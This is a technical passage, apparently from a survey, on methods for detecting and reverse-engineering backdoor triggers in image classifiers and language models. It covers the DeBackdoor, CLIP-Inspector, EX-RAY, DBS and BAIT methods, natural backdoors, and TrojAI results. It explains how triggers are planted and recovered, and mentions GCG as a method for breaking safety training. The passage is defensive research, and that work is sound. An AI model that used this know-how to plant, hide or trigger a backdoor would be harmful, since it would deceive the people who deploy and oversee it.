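1. Choose a family of triggers, such as patches, and a candidate class. Start from a random trigger in that family.
2. Make a small random change. For a patch, this could be a different colour for one pixel, a new position or a new shape.
3. Compute the score on a small batch of clean images, and keep the change if the score rises.
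4. If the score falls, keep the change anyway with a probability that starts near 1 and drops towards 0 over the course of the search. The early detours help the search leave a local optimum.
5. Flag the model if the final score is above 95%.

DeBackdoor doesn't need gradients, so its masks for patches can be strictly 0 or 1, and it can look for other kinds of trigger by searching over the numbers that define them. For WaNet, these numbers are the shifts on the attacker's coarse grid. DeBackdoor tries grids from 3 by 3 to 6 by 6, so it searches over 18 to 72 numbers instead of the thousands in a mask and pattern.

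To detect the LIRA attack, Popovic and colleagues search for one fixed noise pattern, although the attacker's noise differs for every image. This works because training a network on input-dependent triggers also seems to make it respond to some fixed patterns, which they call a by-product of the attack. Varying the trigger between images may therefore protect an attacker less than expected.

The table gives their average scores, in per cent, for infected and clean models. In the all-to-all attacks, each source class has its own target class, so DeBackdoor searches with images from one source class at a time.

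| Attack | CIFAR-10, infected / clean | GTSRB, infected / clean | MNIST, infected / clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet, one target class | 99.9 / 28.8 | 99.8 / 46.9 | 99.9 / 48.1 |
| WaNet, all-to-all | 97.8 / 28.8 | 99.7 / 46.9 | 99.5 / 48.1 |
| LIRA, one target class | 75.0 / 15.8 | 93.4 / 10.2 | 98.6 / 16.0 |
| LIRA, all-to-all | 67.8 / 15.8 | 59.3 / 10.2 | 97.5 / 16.0 |

Popovic and colleagues report an area under the ROC curve of 1.00 for both attacks on all three datasets, so some threshold separates the infected models from the clean ones. The 95% threshold fails to do so for LIRA, because the average infected CIFAR-10 model scores only 75.0. A defender with one such model and no examples to calibrate on would probably accept it as clean.

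The clean scores in the table are also identical for both kinds of attack, which suggests that the clean models were not searched separately for each source class. They might have scored higher if they had been, because such a search takes the best result from many more attempts.

DeBackdoor was tested for patch and blended triggers on about 2,000 models from the Trojan Detection Challenge. It separated infected from clean models perfectly except for patches on MNIST, where the area under the curve was 0.90. Some of those patches were 10 by 10 pixels, large enough to redraw a digit in a 28-by-28 image, so the search could find a successful trigger in clean models too.

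DeBackdoor evaluates each class by its own score, so several infected classes can't mask one another as they can with the anomaly index. But the defender must know the trigger's family, or try each family she can think of, and must set a size limit that excludes patches that would fool any model.

DeBackdoor still needs some clean images. Chen, Fu and colleagues had earlier tried to do without them in *DeepInspect* by reconstructing images from the model itself. The defender starts from an arbitrary input and adjusts its pixels until the model assigns it to a chosen class with high confidence, then repeats this for every class. The Trojan Attack uses much the same method to replace missing training data.

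DeepInspect then trains one generator network that produces triggers for all classes, instead of running a separate search for each. The generator's loss penalises triggers that fail to send the reconstructed images to the requested class, images that look artificial to the model, and triggers whose total size exceeds a limit. The defender compares trigger sizes across classes with a variant of the anomaly index that uses only the smaller half of the sizes.

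Chen and colleagues call the method black-box, meaning that it needs only the model's outputs. But training the generator uses gradients that pass through the model, and a defender without the weights would have to estimate them from many queries.

DeepInspect made no errors when Chen and colleagues tested it on five infected models and their clean counterparts. Neural Cleanse missed three sizes of square trigger on GTSRB, including one of 2 by 2 pixels, but the researchers had given it the reconstructed images instead of the clean ones it was designed for. With clean images, it performed comparably to DeepInspect. The shared generator saved time on large models. DeepInspect was 9.7 times as fast as Neural Cleanse on a face model with 2,622 classes, although it was slower on MNIST and GTSRB.

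### Searching in another space

A warp changes an image's pixels in a complicated way, but its effect inside the network may be simple. FeatureRE, from 2022, searches for that effect in the image's features, which are the outputs of one of the network's inner layers. In an infected model, one group of neurons takes nearly the same values for every triggered image, and the network outputs the target class regardless of the other neurons. Geometrically, the features of triggered images lie on a hyperplane, the many-dimensional equivalent of a flat surface.

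FeatureRE searches for an image transformation and a mask over neurons instead of pixels. The transformed images must resemble the originals, the network must assign them to the candidate class, and the masked neurons must take nearly constant values. Reese and colleagues report that it has a detection accuracy of 93% on attacks that include BadNets and WaNet. They warn that methods of this kind may transfer less well between network architectures.

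UNICORN, from 2023, keeps the mask and pattern but lets the search choose where to apply them. Its triggered image is

x′ = φ⁻¹( (1 − m) · φ(x) + m · Δ )

where φ is a transformation that the search learns along with m and Δ, and φ⁻¹ turns the result back into an image. If φ leaves the image as it is, this is the Neural Cleanse formula. If φ splits the image into fine and coarse detail, the mask can select one level of detail across the whole picture. UNICORN assumes that, in some such space, the trigger amounts to replacing a few values with fixed ones.

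The triggers that UNICORN recovered had an average attack success rate of 95.60% across nine network architectures and eight attacks. UNICORN can therefore find working triggers in infected models, but a method this flexible might also find them in clean models. The success rate alone is therefore weak evidence of how well it would detect a backdoor.

BTI-DBF, which Xu, Huang and colleagues introduced in 2024, begins with the features that the network needs for its ordinary task. Let g be the part of the network that computes the features and h the part that turns them into class probabilities. The first step looks for a mask m over the features that minimises

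ℓ(y, h(m · g(x))) − ℓ(y, h((1 − m) · g(x)))

on clean images x with correct classes y. The network should recognise the images from the features that m keeps and fail to recognise them from the rest. The second step trains a generator G, which makes small changes to an image, to minimise

‖m · (g(G(x)) − g(x))‖ − ‖(1 − m) · (g(G(x)) − g(x))‖

where the double bars stand for the length of a vector. The altered image should keep its ordinary features and change the remaining ones as much as possible. In an infected model, those remaining features should include the ones that respond to the trigger.

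Neither step uses a candidate class, so one search covers the whole model, however many classes it has. The target class is the one the model assigns to most of the altered images. The new assumption is that ordinary and backdoor features are in different neurons. That was only partly true of the YouTube Face model, where pruning the backdoor's neurons also lowered accuracy by 16 points because many of them helped to recognise faces.

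Features can also help when the trigger isn't confined to the image. In a model that answers written questions about pictures, an attacker can split the trigger so that the backdoor activates only if the picture contains a patch and the question contains a certain word. TIJO, another SRI method, searches for both halves together. It looks for the visual half in the features that an object detector passes to the rest of the model, because a search over pixels would have to work back through the detector. TIJO raised the area under the ROC curve on such models from 0.6 to 0.92.

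### Fixing the size and comparing success rates

Neural Cleanse holds the success rate above 99% and compares trigger sizes. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) instead limits how far any pixel can change and compares how well the best pattern works for each class.

The method is meant for CLIP models that an outside company has adapted to a customer's task. CLIP turns an image and a written description of each class into lists of numbers, and chooses the class whose list is most similar to the image's. In the adaptations the study examines, the parts of CLIP that produce these lists stay fixed. The company trains only a small extra network that adjusts the class descriptions to suit each image, and a dishonest company can hide a backdoor in that network.

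For each class c, the search looks for a pattern δ that minimises the average over clean images of

−[ l_c(x + δ) − max l_k(x + δ) ], where the maximum covers every class k other than c

Here l_c is the model's similarity score for class c. The search tries to raise the candidate class's score above the highest score of any other class. It can change each pixel value by at most 4 levels on the 0 to 255 scale. The defender needs about 1,000 images, which can be unlabelled and come from unrelated classes. She then combines each class's success rate with its average loss during the search, and flags any class whose combined score stands out by more than 2 standard deviations.

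With such a tight limit, the search can't find a working pattern for most classes. On models infected with BadCLIP, an attack designed for this kind of adaptation, the pattern recovered for the target class caused 91.09% of images to be classified as that class. The average for the other classes was 4.62%. With the Neural Cleanse search, the success rate was about 99% for every class.

The study compared the two methods and the pixel-wise search on 50 models, one clean and four infected for each of ten image datasets. It searched 50 classes in each model. None of the attacks used an opaque patch. BadCLIP adds faint noise to the whole image, and SIBA adds it to about 3% of the pixels. The table shows the results for the infected models.

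| Attack | CLIP-Inspector: targets found / clean classes flagged | Pixel-wise search | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadCLIP | 9 of 10 / 0 | 6 of 10 / 11 | 1 of 10 / 30 |
| Blended | 10 of 10 / 1 | 10 of 10 / 8 | 2 of 10 / 24 |
| SIBA | 10 of 10 / 0 | 6 of 10 / 15 | 0 of 10 / 32 |
| WaNet | 8 of 10 / 1 | 2 of 10 / 11 | 1 of 10 / 35 |

Over all 50 models, the area under the ROC curve was 0.973 for CLIP-Inspector, 0.687 for the pixel-wise search and 0.495 for Neural Cleanse, which is no better than guessing. CLIP-Inspector took less than an hour for 50 classes, compared with 8 hours for the pixel-wise search and 6 for Neural Cleanse.

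Neural Cleanse failed even though the target class's mask was at least 13,000 units smaller than the largest mask among the other classes. Other clean classes could still have had masks as small as the target's, and the many false flags suggest that they often did. Even in the clean model, the class used for comparison had a mask about 7,500 units smaller than the largest.

Neural Cleanse may also have stopped too early. The study ran it for five passes through 1,000 images, while Wang and colleagues used whole training sets and continued until the mask had almost stopped shrinking. A longer search might have separated the classes better.

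CLIP-Inspector's limit of 4 levels is exactly the limit that BadCLIP uses, an advantage that a real defender might not have. This can't explain all of its success, though, because the blended triggers changed pixels by 40 levels or more, and it still found the target class in all ten of those models. It also found eight of the ten WaNet backdoors using a fixed pattern that doesn't resemble a warp, which fits the idea that these attacks leave fixed triggers as by-products.

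A repair experiment gives further evidence that the recovered patterns use the planted backdoor. Fine-tuning the infected models on correctly labelled images with the recovered pattern added reduced the average attack success rate from 84.4% to 6.1%. The rate fell only to 52.7% with random noise and to 47.0% with a pattern recovered for the wrong class.

The method made its three errors on datasets where the underlying classifier was weak. On one of them, a collection of aircraft models, even the clean classifier was right only about a third of the time. When a classifier separates its classes poorly, small changes can push images into many of them, so the target class no longer stands out.

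The comparison doesn't include FeatureRE and UNICORN. *CLIP-Inspector* argues that both methods rely on a backdoor changing the image's features, which hardly change in these models because the hidden behaviour works through the class descriptions. The paper doesn't test this claim, but the argument illustrates how a search in another space depends on choosing the right space.

### Using a search on the wrong attack

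An older experiment on ordinary image classifiers shows the same dependence. In *BEAGLE*, Cheng, Tao and colleagues (2023) ran several search methods on five kinds of backdoor, with 20 infected and 20 clean models for each. Two of the backdoors used coloured polygons, one working on every class and the other on a single source class. Two used the Instagram filters Nashville and Toaster, which recolour the whole photograph. The fifth was WaNet.

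ABS looks for neurons that a backdoor seems to have taken over, then searches for a trigger that activates them, one pair of classes at a time. Its filter version replaces the mask and pattern with a linear formula for changing colours. The table gives the share of models that each method classified correctly, where guessing would give 0.50.

| Attack | Neural Cleanse | ABS | ABS, filter version | BEAGLE |
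|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, all classes | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Patch, one source class | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.90 |
| Nashville filter | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Toaster filter | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| WaNet | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.95 |

Neural Cleanse works well on the attack it was designed for but performs close to chance on three of the other four attacks. ABS does better on source-specific patches because it searches pairs of classes. The version of ABS for filters detects Nashville, which changes the values in one colour channel, but misses Toaster, a filter from the same app. Toaster's effect doesn't fit a linear formula, so it may require a different search.

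Cheng and colleagues also examined how the methods fail on WaNet. In their example, Neural Cleanse returned a trigger so large that it resembled the natural features of the target class, much as a cat pasted onto any photograph might make a model answer "cat". The filter version of ABS found a pattern that worked on only 20% of images. Cheng and colleagues reported similar problems with other search methods, including TABOR and K-Arm.

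Defenders often respond by running several searches in turn, each for a different attack, and flagging the model if any search finds a trigger. DeBackdoor, with its list of trigger families, is a recent example. Cheng and colleagues object that this works only when the defender knows the likely attacks in advance. Competitors in TrojAI knew them because the organisers described the triggers before each round.

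BEAGLE gets this information from attacks that have already been detected. It takes about ten triggered images, separates each into a clean image and a trigger, and sorts the triggers by type. For each type, it identifies what the triggers have in common and builds a search for similar backdoors in other models. Copying the recovered triggers directly onto images for other models was less reliable, with accuracies from 0.55 to 0.83, because attackers using the same method choose different shapes, colours and positions.

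The results in the table's last column therefore depend on triggered images, which Neural Cleanse was designed not to need. A defender who has just received a model has none of her own, so she can use BEAGLE only if someone else has suffered the same kind of attack and kept the images.

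## Weaknesses in clean models that look like backdoors

A small recovered trigger shows that a model has a weakness, but not that an attacker put it there. When the model is clean, researchers call this weakness a natural backdoor.

### The smallest adversarial patch

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, point out that Neural Cleanse uses the same computation as the adversarial patch, an existing attack on clean models. An adversarial patch is a picture that makes an unmodified model assign almost any image containing it to a class the attacker chose. The attacker makes the patch by keeping the model's weights fixed and adjusting the patch's pixels until it works. Neural Cleanse does the same for each class but adds a penalty for size, so it computes the smallest adversarial patch for that class.

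Patches and triggers also fool a model in a similar way, by adding a feature that the model treats as evidence for a class. A large enough patch can fool any image classifier, so Neural Cleanse can only use size to tell a backdoored model from a clean one. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov believe it relies on an unstated intuition that patches for clean models are large relative to the image and planted triggers are small. Observation 2, that uninfected classes need much larger changes, comes close to stating this, but Wang and colleagues checked it on only six infected models. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov planted a backdoor in an ImageNet classifier with a single-pixel trigger, but a defender also needs to know how small a natural trigger in a clean model can be.

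### Small triggers that nobody planted

When Lukas and Kerschbaum ran Neural Cleanse on CIFAR-10, it returned a pattern that looks like an aeroplane. The model classified almost every image with this pattern as an aeroplane, although no attacker had targeted that class. Neural Cleanse looks for a trigger with a success rate this high for every class, so this pattern would cause a false alarm only if it were also much smaller than the other classes' triggers. Lukas and Kerschbaum think such patterns can also hide real backdoors, because the search may find one of them instead of the planted trigger.

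Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *EX-RAY*, describe a small patch they found for a clean ImageNet model they had downloaded. The patch is 25 by 25 pixels and makes the model classify 78% of hummingbird pictures as juncos, another kind of bird. It would cover about 1% of a 224 by 224 pixel image, much like the white squares in the BadNets models. Up close, it shows what look like a junco's eyes and beak. The patch wouldn't meet Neural Cleanse's 99% requirement, and it was made for one source class. It is more of a problem for scanners that search pairs of classes, because they have many more chances to find something like it.

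*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) claims that most kinds of planted backdoor have natural counterparts in models trained on clean data. Its examples include a trigger patch for an ordinary 16-layer network and counterparts of more complicated attacks in a downloaded model. The paper compares these weaknesses to vulnerabilities in conventional software, which exist without anyone planting them.

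### How clean data creates shortcuts

A BadNets trigger works because it predicts the target class in the training data, but honest data contains plenty of predictive features as well.

A clean model can look backdoored when two of its classes are nearly the same. In Round 2 of TrojAI, the models classified artificial traffic signs, and two of the classes in one clean model were blue octagons that differed only in a small symbol at the centre. ABS found a patch that changed the model's prediction from one class to the other, and the patch resembled the second class's symbol. Both ABS and Neural Cleanse reported the model as infected, although it had learned its task correctly and the patch was small only because the signs differed so little.

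In other cases, the model learns something that often appears alongside the object, such as the grass behind cows. Reese and colleagues describe a classifier trained on aerial photographs of many schools with playing fields but few military bases with them. It might classify a base with a football pitch as a school. An army that knew this could disguise its base by building a pitch, without touching the model or its training data.

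### Natural trojans in the TrojAI programme

For each of the first 12 rounds, the TrojAI evaluators took every team's best detector and counted how many of these detectors classified each clean model correctly. They called a model a "natural vulnerability candidate" if no more than half did. They found 126 candidates among 1,730 clean models, or about 7%. The share was between 4% and 14% in nine rounds and at most 3% in the other three.

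These models are only candidates because several detectors can make the same mistake for reasons unrelated to a natural backdoor. The evaluators compared the candidates' training settings with those of 10,000 random groups of models. In Round 4, the candidates tended to have the strongest adversarial training, which uses deliberately altered inputs to make a model harder to fool. In Round 5, which used text classifiers, half of the candidates were trained on just one of the 11 datasets, Amazon grocery reviews. Neither pattern held in every round, and detectors correctly classified many clean models with the same settings.

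The link with adversarial training is odd because, according to Liu and colleagues, the organisers introduced adversarial training in Round 3 to suppress natural triggers. The training may have interfered with the detectors in some other way.

The number of natural backdoors found also depends on the detector. Only 2 of the 72 clean test models in Round 2 misled half of the teams. But Liu and colleagues, who competed in the programme, say that up to 40% of that round's 552 clean training models had natural backdoors that were hard to tell from planted ones. Presumably the teams' best detectors had become good at ignoring natural backdoors.

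In a second study, the evaluators tried to create patches that would work as triggers. They used the traffic-sign models from Round 11, both clean and infected, and placed patches of three sizes either on the sign or in a corner of the background. The smallest patches on the sign covered 5% to 15% of it, the same share as the triggers planted in that round.

Large patches in the background worked consistently well, because the model treated the patch as the main sign. The smallest background patches typically worked less than 20% of the time, though a few did much better. Results for clean and infected models were similar, except that some of the smaller patches on signs had very high success rates in infected models, many of them because they activated the backdoor. Among small patches that worked more than 80% of the time and whose source class had a planted trigger, 73% made the model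 classify images as that trigger's target class.

After the evaluators excluded patches that shared a source or target class with a planted trigger, no small patch on a sign seems to have worked more than 80% of the time, while the planted triggers worked almost every time. The sentence reporting the 80% limit appears to be missing a "not", since as printed it contradicts the 73% figure. Black squares, random noise and pictures of unfamiliar signs did worse than the optimised patches, so covering part of the sign doesn't by itself explain the results.

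Reese and colleagues conclude that planted triggers are effectively a different class of attack and that natural weaknesses don't appear to have distorted the programme's scores. Their choice of Round 11 weakens the second conclusion. Only one of that round's 108 clean models had misled half of the teams, the lowest share in any round, so there were hardly any false alarms for natural patches to explain. Round 3, with 11 such models among 144 clean image models, would have been a better test.

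A third study measured shortcuts like the football pitch. The evaluators took images of one class, divided them into two groups by an incidental attribute such as the time of day, and compared the model's error rates, p and p′. With n and n′ images in the groups and an error rate of p* over both together, the score is

z = (p − p′) / √( p*(1 − p*) · (1/n + 1/n′) )

They applied it to a satellite-image classifier with 67% accuracy. For military facilities, comparing pictures taken between 8 and 9 a.m. with all the others gave a score of −14.3. A difference this large is very unlikely to be chance, even though the evaluators chose the most extreme of many time windows. But the score grows with the number of images, so it doesn't show how much an attacker could gain. Error rates of 33% and 30% would give a score of 1.4 with 1,000 images in each group and 14.4 with 100,000. The evaluators also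 left for later the question of whether models with high scores cause more false alarms.

The chapter on language models provides much less evidence. It defines a natural trojan as harmful behaviour set off by a pattern that the model learned from untampered data, such as toxic answers to a certain phrasing after training on biased text. But its experiments examine only planted triggers, measuring how much weight infected Llama-2 and Gemma-2 models give to the trigger word when they process a prompt. They therefore don't show how common natural trojans are in language models or how reliably they work.

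### Why a trigger can't be told from a feature without assumptions

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that no detector can solve this problem in general, because a planted trigger can be indistinguishable from a feature that was already in the data. They pasted hats onto some cat pictures in ImageNet without changing their labels. Adding a hat to pictures from other classes then pushed the trained model towards "cat". Similar pictures could appear in a dataset nobody had tampered with, since some people put hats on their cats.

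An attacker may not have to alter the training data. Khaddaj and colleagues note that adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ImageNet model classify the picture as a tennis ball, and that antlers make CIFAR-10 models more likely to predict "deer".

Their argument is about finding poisoned examples in training data, but it also applies to a defender who has only the model. If the same training set could have come from an attacker or an honest collector, so could the model trained on it, and inspecting the weights won't reveal which. A yellow square stuck on hundreds of stop signs is easier to judge because nobody expects to find that in ordinary data. But this expectation is itself an assumption about the data, and Khaddaj and colleagues argue that every defence needs one. Neural Cleanse assumes that triggers are small, so it can miss a trigger such as a hat, which also looks ordinary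 to a person.

The assumption they propose instead is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. Take a feature such as "contains a hat", and let g(k) be the model's average output on images with that feature when k of the training images also have it. The output here is a margin, which is higher the more strongly the model favours the class given in the data. The feature's strength is the gain from one more training example:

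s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

If the attacker poisons p images, the trigger's strength at some fixed fraction of p must exceed that of every other feature that appears in p images. This is plausible because a successful attack must raise g from a low value with no poisoned images to a high value with p of them, so g must rise steeply somewhere in between. If another feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and the defender would have no reason to flag the planted one instead.

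However, a backdoor's effectiveness may not rise steeply at the number of poisoned images where the defender measures it. In one of eight attacks on CIFAR-10, the backdoor was already fully effective with half of the poisoned images, so adding one more made no difference and the measured strength was about zero. The rise appeared only when training used 30% of the data instead of 50%.

To find the strongest feature, Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 models for each attack on random subsets of the data. They used these models to estimate how each training image affects a model's output on every other image, then looked for groups of images that strongly reinforce one another. They removed the most suspicious images, usually 10% of the training set, and trained a new model on the rest. Across the eight attacks, accuracy on triggered images rose from between 11% and 76% to between 83% and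 85%, while clean accuracy fell by 1.6 to 3.3 points.

This method inspects the training images, so a defender who has only the finished model can't use it. It also doesn't establish whether an attacker added the strongest feature, so on a clean dataset it would remove images with some natural feature.

### Comparing a trigger with the differences between classes

EX-RAY uses an assumption that a defender can check with the model and a few clean images of each class. Suppose that a scanner such as ABS or Neural Cleanse has found a trigger that turns images of class V into class T. If the trigger is natural, it should consist of the features that distinguish V from T anyway, like the symbol on the blue octagon. A planted trigger should use other features. EX-RAY tests this as follows:

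1. Choose one of the network's inner layers. Find the smallest set of neurons whose outputs, when swapped between images of V and images of T, also swap the model's answers. Record it as a mask, M₁, with a value from 0 to 1 for each neuron.
2. Repeat this with images of V and the same images with the recovered trigger added. Call the result M₂.
3. Treat the trigger as natural if the two masks overlap enough.

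The condition in the third step is

Σ min(M₁, M₂) > β · min(Σ M₁, Σ M₂)

where the sums run over all the neurons and β is a threshold between 0 and 1. In an invented layer of five neurons, let M₁ be (0, 0, 1, 0, 1). If M₂ is (0, 0, 1, 0, 0.8), the overlap is 1.8. The smaller of the two masks also adds up to 1.8, so the overlap is complete and the trigger looks natural. If M₂ is (1, 1, 0, 0, 0.2), the overlap is 0.2 out of a possible 2, and the trigger looks planted.

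The search for a mask can end in a local minimum, so two masks may differ even when the trigger is natural. EX-RAY therefore tries each mask in place of the other as well, and classifies the trigger as natural if the swaps still work on more than 80% of the images.

The swap has to work in both directions because a trigger can change the model's prediction by hiding V's features as well as by adding T's. In one clean model, the one-way masks shared only one entry, while the two-way masks largely agreed.

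Liu and colleagues applied EX-RAY to the triggers that ABS found in over a thousand models. In the table, each arrow goes from the result for ABS alone to the result with EX-RAY added.

| Models | Infected models detected | Clean models flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrojAI Round 2, polygon triggers | 254 → 198 of 276 | 218 → 19 of 552 | 71% → 88% |
| TrojAI Round 2, filter triggers | 260 → 204 of 276 | 293 → 32 of 552 | 63% → 87% |
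| TrojAI Round 3, polygon triggers | 235 → 200 of 252 | 208 → 46 of 504 | 70% → 87% |
| TrojAI Round 3, filter triggers | 213 → 149 of 252 | 334 → 39 of 504 | 53% → 81% |
| TrojAI Round 4, polygon triggers | 137 → 105 of 143 | 355 → 53 of 504 | 44% → 86% |
| TrojAI Round 4, filter triggers | 331 → 242 of 361 | 376 → 46 of 504 | 53% → 81% |
| ImageNet, patch triggers | 7 → 7 of 7 | 7 → 0 of 17 | 71% → 100% |

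EX-RAY removed at least 78% of the false alarms in every row. In the TrojAI rounds it also discarded 15% to 30% of the correct detections, although Liu and colleagues describe the increase in missed backdoors as small. For polygon triggers in Round 2, the number of infected models that passed as clean rose from 22 to 78. A defender who worries more about missing a backdoor than about wasting effort on clean models might prefer the false alarms.

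The baseline was also unusually bad because Liu and colleagues deliberately set ABS to search for large triggers. The polygons planted in Round 2 ranged from 85 to 3,200 pixels, and a scanner that allowed for the largest would have flagged over 400 of the 552 clean models. For the programme's hidden test models, they could tune the settings on the training models first. On those test models, EX-RAY raised the area under the ROC curve from 0.74 to 0.89 in Round 2, from 0.82 to 0.90 in Round 3 and from 0.55 to 0.90 in Round 4.

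EX-RAY classifies triggers by the features they use, not by their origin, so these results don't refute Khaddaj and colleagues. Hats don't distinguish cats from dogs, so EX-RAY would probably classify a hat trigger as planted even if the hats occurred naturally in the training photographs. It could also classify an attacker's trigger as natural if the trigger imitates the target class.

### False alarm or true warning

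A natural backdoor is a false alarm if the defender is checking for sabotage, but it may correctly warn her that an outsider could make the model fail with a sticker.

EX-RAY favours the first reading, arguing that the maker of a bird classifier isn't to blame when two species look alike, and that a backdoor scanner should raise as few false alarms as a virus scanner. The comparison with software vulnerabilities supports the second reading. The TrojAI final report contains both views. Its summary warns that attackers could exploit natural trojans just like planted ones, but its patch study found the natural ones weaker.

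The warning matters more when the natural trigger is small and reliable. The junco patch fails on 22% of hummingbirds, which may not bother an attacker who can try several times. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) points out that anyone can potentially exploit a natural weakness, while the backdoors it constructs work only for someone with a secret key. An ordinary BadNets trigger lacks this protection, because a stranger with the weights can recover a working version of it. But whoever planted a backdoor already knows the trigger and presumably intends to use it.

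A trigger's origin therefore matters less in deciding whether to deploy a model than its size, its success rate and whether an outsider could get it into the input. Some protections work regardless of origin. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov note that a model mathematically guaranteed to resist input changes up to a certain size is also safe from any backdoor whose trigger is within that size.

Whether a backdoor was planted or arose naturally matters more when choosing a repair. Liu and colleagues found planted backdoors easier to weaken than natural ones. A natural backdoor may reflect a real similarity between classes. If two signs differ only in a tiny symbol, retraining can't make the signs less alike. But if the model has learned to associate playing fields with schools, the defender can add training pictures of schools without playing fields and of playing fields at other sites.

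Whether a weakness was planted matters most when deciding what to do about the supplier. A defender who believes someone planted a backdoor may reject the supplier's other models or make an accusation, but a small recovered trigger is poor grounds for either. If she can get the training data, she could have someone she trusts train a second model on it. A weakness that appears in both models probably comes from the data, although an attacker could have poisoned the data.

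## Searching for triggers in language models

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It converts each token to a list of numbers, called an embedding, and does the rest of its computation on those numbers. Searching for triggers in text raises three problems that don't arise with images.

Neural Cleanse can use gradients to search for image triggers because pixel values can change by small amounts. Tokens are discrete, so no token lies partway between two others. A defender can calculate how to improve a token's embedding, but the result usually doesn't match any real token, so nobody could type it into a prompt. Trying every combination of real tokens takes too long. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 1.25 × 10^14 three-token sequences, which would take about four years to try at a million per second, and testing each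 one properly means running the model on several prompts. There are about 10^47 possible ten-token triggers.

The target is also harder to guess. Neural Cleanse runs one search for each class, but a model that writes text can produce any sequence of tokens. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *BAIT*, give the example of a seven-token target in Llama 2, whose vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. There are 32,000^7 (about 3.4 × 10^31) possible targets of that length, and the defender would need a separate trigger search for each.

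The target may not have a fixed wording. An attacker might want a coding assistant to insert security flaws when the trigger appears, and the flawed code would differ for every request. The defender then has no target text to put into the loss function.

### Text classifiers

A model that sorts film reviews into positive and negative has only two classes, so the defender can try each as the target, and only the first problem remains. Two methods from 2022 address that problem by searching over mixtures of words.

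Liu, Shen and colleagues observe in *PICCOLO* (2022) that earlier scanners for text models worked well on triggers of a single character or word but less well on complex ones. Their method needs the model and a few clean texts. The defender gives every word a weight instead of choosing a word for the trigger, and gradient descent raises the weights of words that push the clean texts into the candidate class.

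Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense*, use a similar mixture and concentrate on turning it back into real tokens. In their method, DBS, each position in the trigger has a weight w for every token in the dictionary, which has 30,522 tokens for the language model BERT. The share of token j in the mixture is

α_j = exp(w_j / τ) / Σ exp(w_k / τ)

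where the sum runs over all tokens k. The shares are positive and add up to 1. The model receives the average of all the token embeddings, weighted by these shares, and the defender can calculate gradients for the weights.

A mixture of thousands of tokens can push every text into the candidate class even when no real token does. The model was trained only on the embeddings of real tokens, so its behaviour between them is largely undefined.

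DBS deals with this through τ, the temperature. Suppose that three tokens have weights of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 5, their shares are 0.40, 0.33 and 0.27. At 1 they are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and at 0.2 the first token has a share of more than 0.99. A low temperature therefore forces the mixture towards one real token. But it also makes the loss change so abruptly from place to place that a search started at a low temperature usually gets stuck. DBS lowers the temperature gradually:

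1. Choose a candidate class and a trigger length. Start at a high temperature and adjust the weights until the clean texts land in the class.
2. Once the loss is very small, lower the temperature and continue from the same weights.
3. If the loss won't become small again, add randomness to the weights. If the search still fails, go back to a higher temperature.
4. Repeat for every class, and flag the model if the lowest loss is below a threshold.

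The third step relies on the fact that a planted trigger works almost every time. Its loss must therefore be close to zero at any temperature, so a result with a higher loss can't be the trigger. Most optimisation problems have no such check for whether a solution is the best one or only a local minimum.

DBS compares losses between models instead of trigger sizes within one, so it can be used on a two-class model, where the anomaly index is useless, but the defender has to learn the threshold from models already known to be infected or clean. The researchers tested DBS on 1,584 models from TrojAI and 120 models with stealthier attacks. It was more accurate than four earlier methods. Its largest advantage over each method ranged from 12.2% to 43.4%. Unlearning the recovered triggers reduced the attack success rate from 98.7% to 5.8%.

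### The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge

In the language-model track of this competition, participants received infected models from the Pythia family and the harmful texts that the attackers had chosen as targets. They therefore had to find only the triggers, not the targets. The two scores were recall, which measured how similar the submitted triggers were to the planted ones, and the reverse-engineering attack success rate, which measured how well the submitted triggers produced the target texts.

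*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) gives results for four search methods.

| Method | Recall | Attack success rate of the recovered triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.14 | – |
| PEZ | 0.105 | 0.052 |
| GBDA | 0.116 | 0.056 |
| UAT | 0.131 | 0.030 |
| GCG, best run | 0.167 | 0.987 |

GCG was originally a method for breaking the safety training of language models. It uses gradients only to shortlist replacement tokens, then tries them in the model and keeps the best. Every string it considers is therefore made of real tokens. When used to search for triggers, it found strings that produced the target nearly every time, but these were hardly more similar to the planted triggers than random guesses.

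Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, call these strings unintended triggers and report that they are hard to tell from intended ones. They are the text equivalent of natural backdoors in image models, so finding a trigger doesn't show that anyone planted it.

Some later methods try to exclude unintended triggers. In a sentiment classifier, the word "magnificent" pushes almost any text towards "positive", but this is correct behaviour. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) therefore removes tokens that are already strongly associated with the suspected target before searching, which requires clean examples for every suspected target. *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models* (Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues, 2025) adds a verification stage after the search. It tests each candidate with paraphrased prompts and small perturbations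 to see whether the candidate behaves like a planted trigger or an ordinary adversarial string.

### Recovering the target instead of the trigger

A real defender knows neither the trigger nor the target. She could search for both together, adjusting the trigger until the model gives the same answer to every prompt. Shen and colleagues tried this with four search methods on a Llama 2 model they had backdoored. After 1,000 steps, every search had a loss of around 4.5, while the planted trigger and target had a loss of 0.1.

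BAIT looks only for the target, the fixed sentence that an attacker trains a language model to give in response to a trigger. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it, so the model also learns to follow each token of the target with the next. If a defender starts the model's answer with the target's first token, the model may complete the sentence even when the prompt doesn't contain the trigger.

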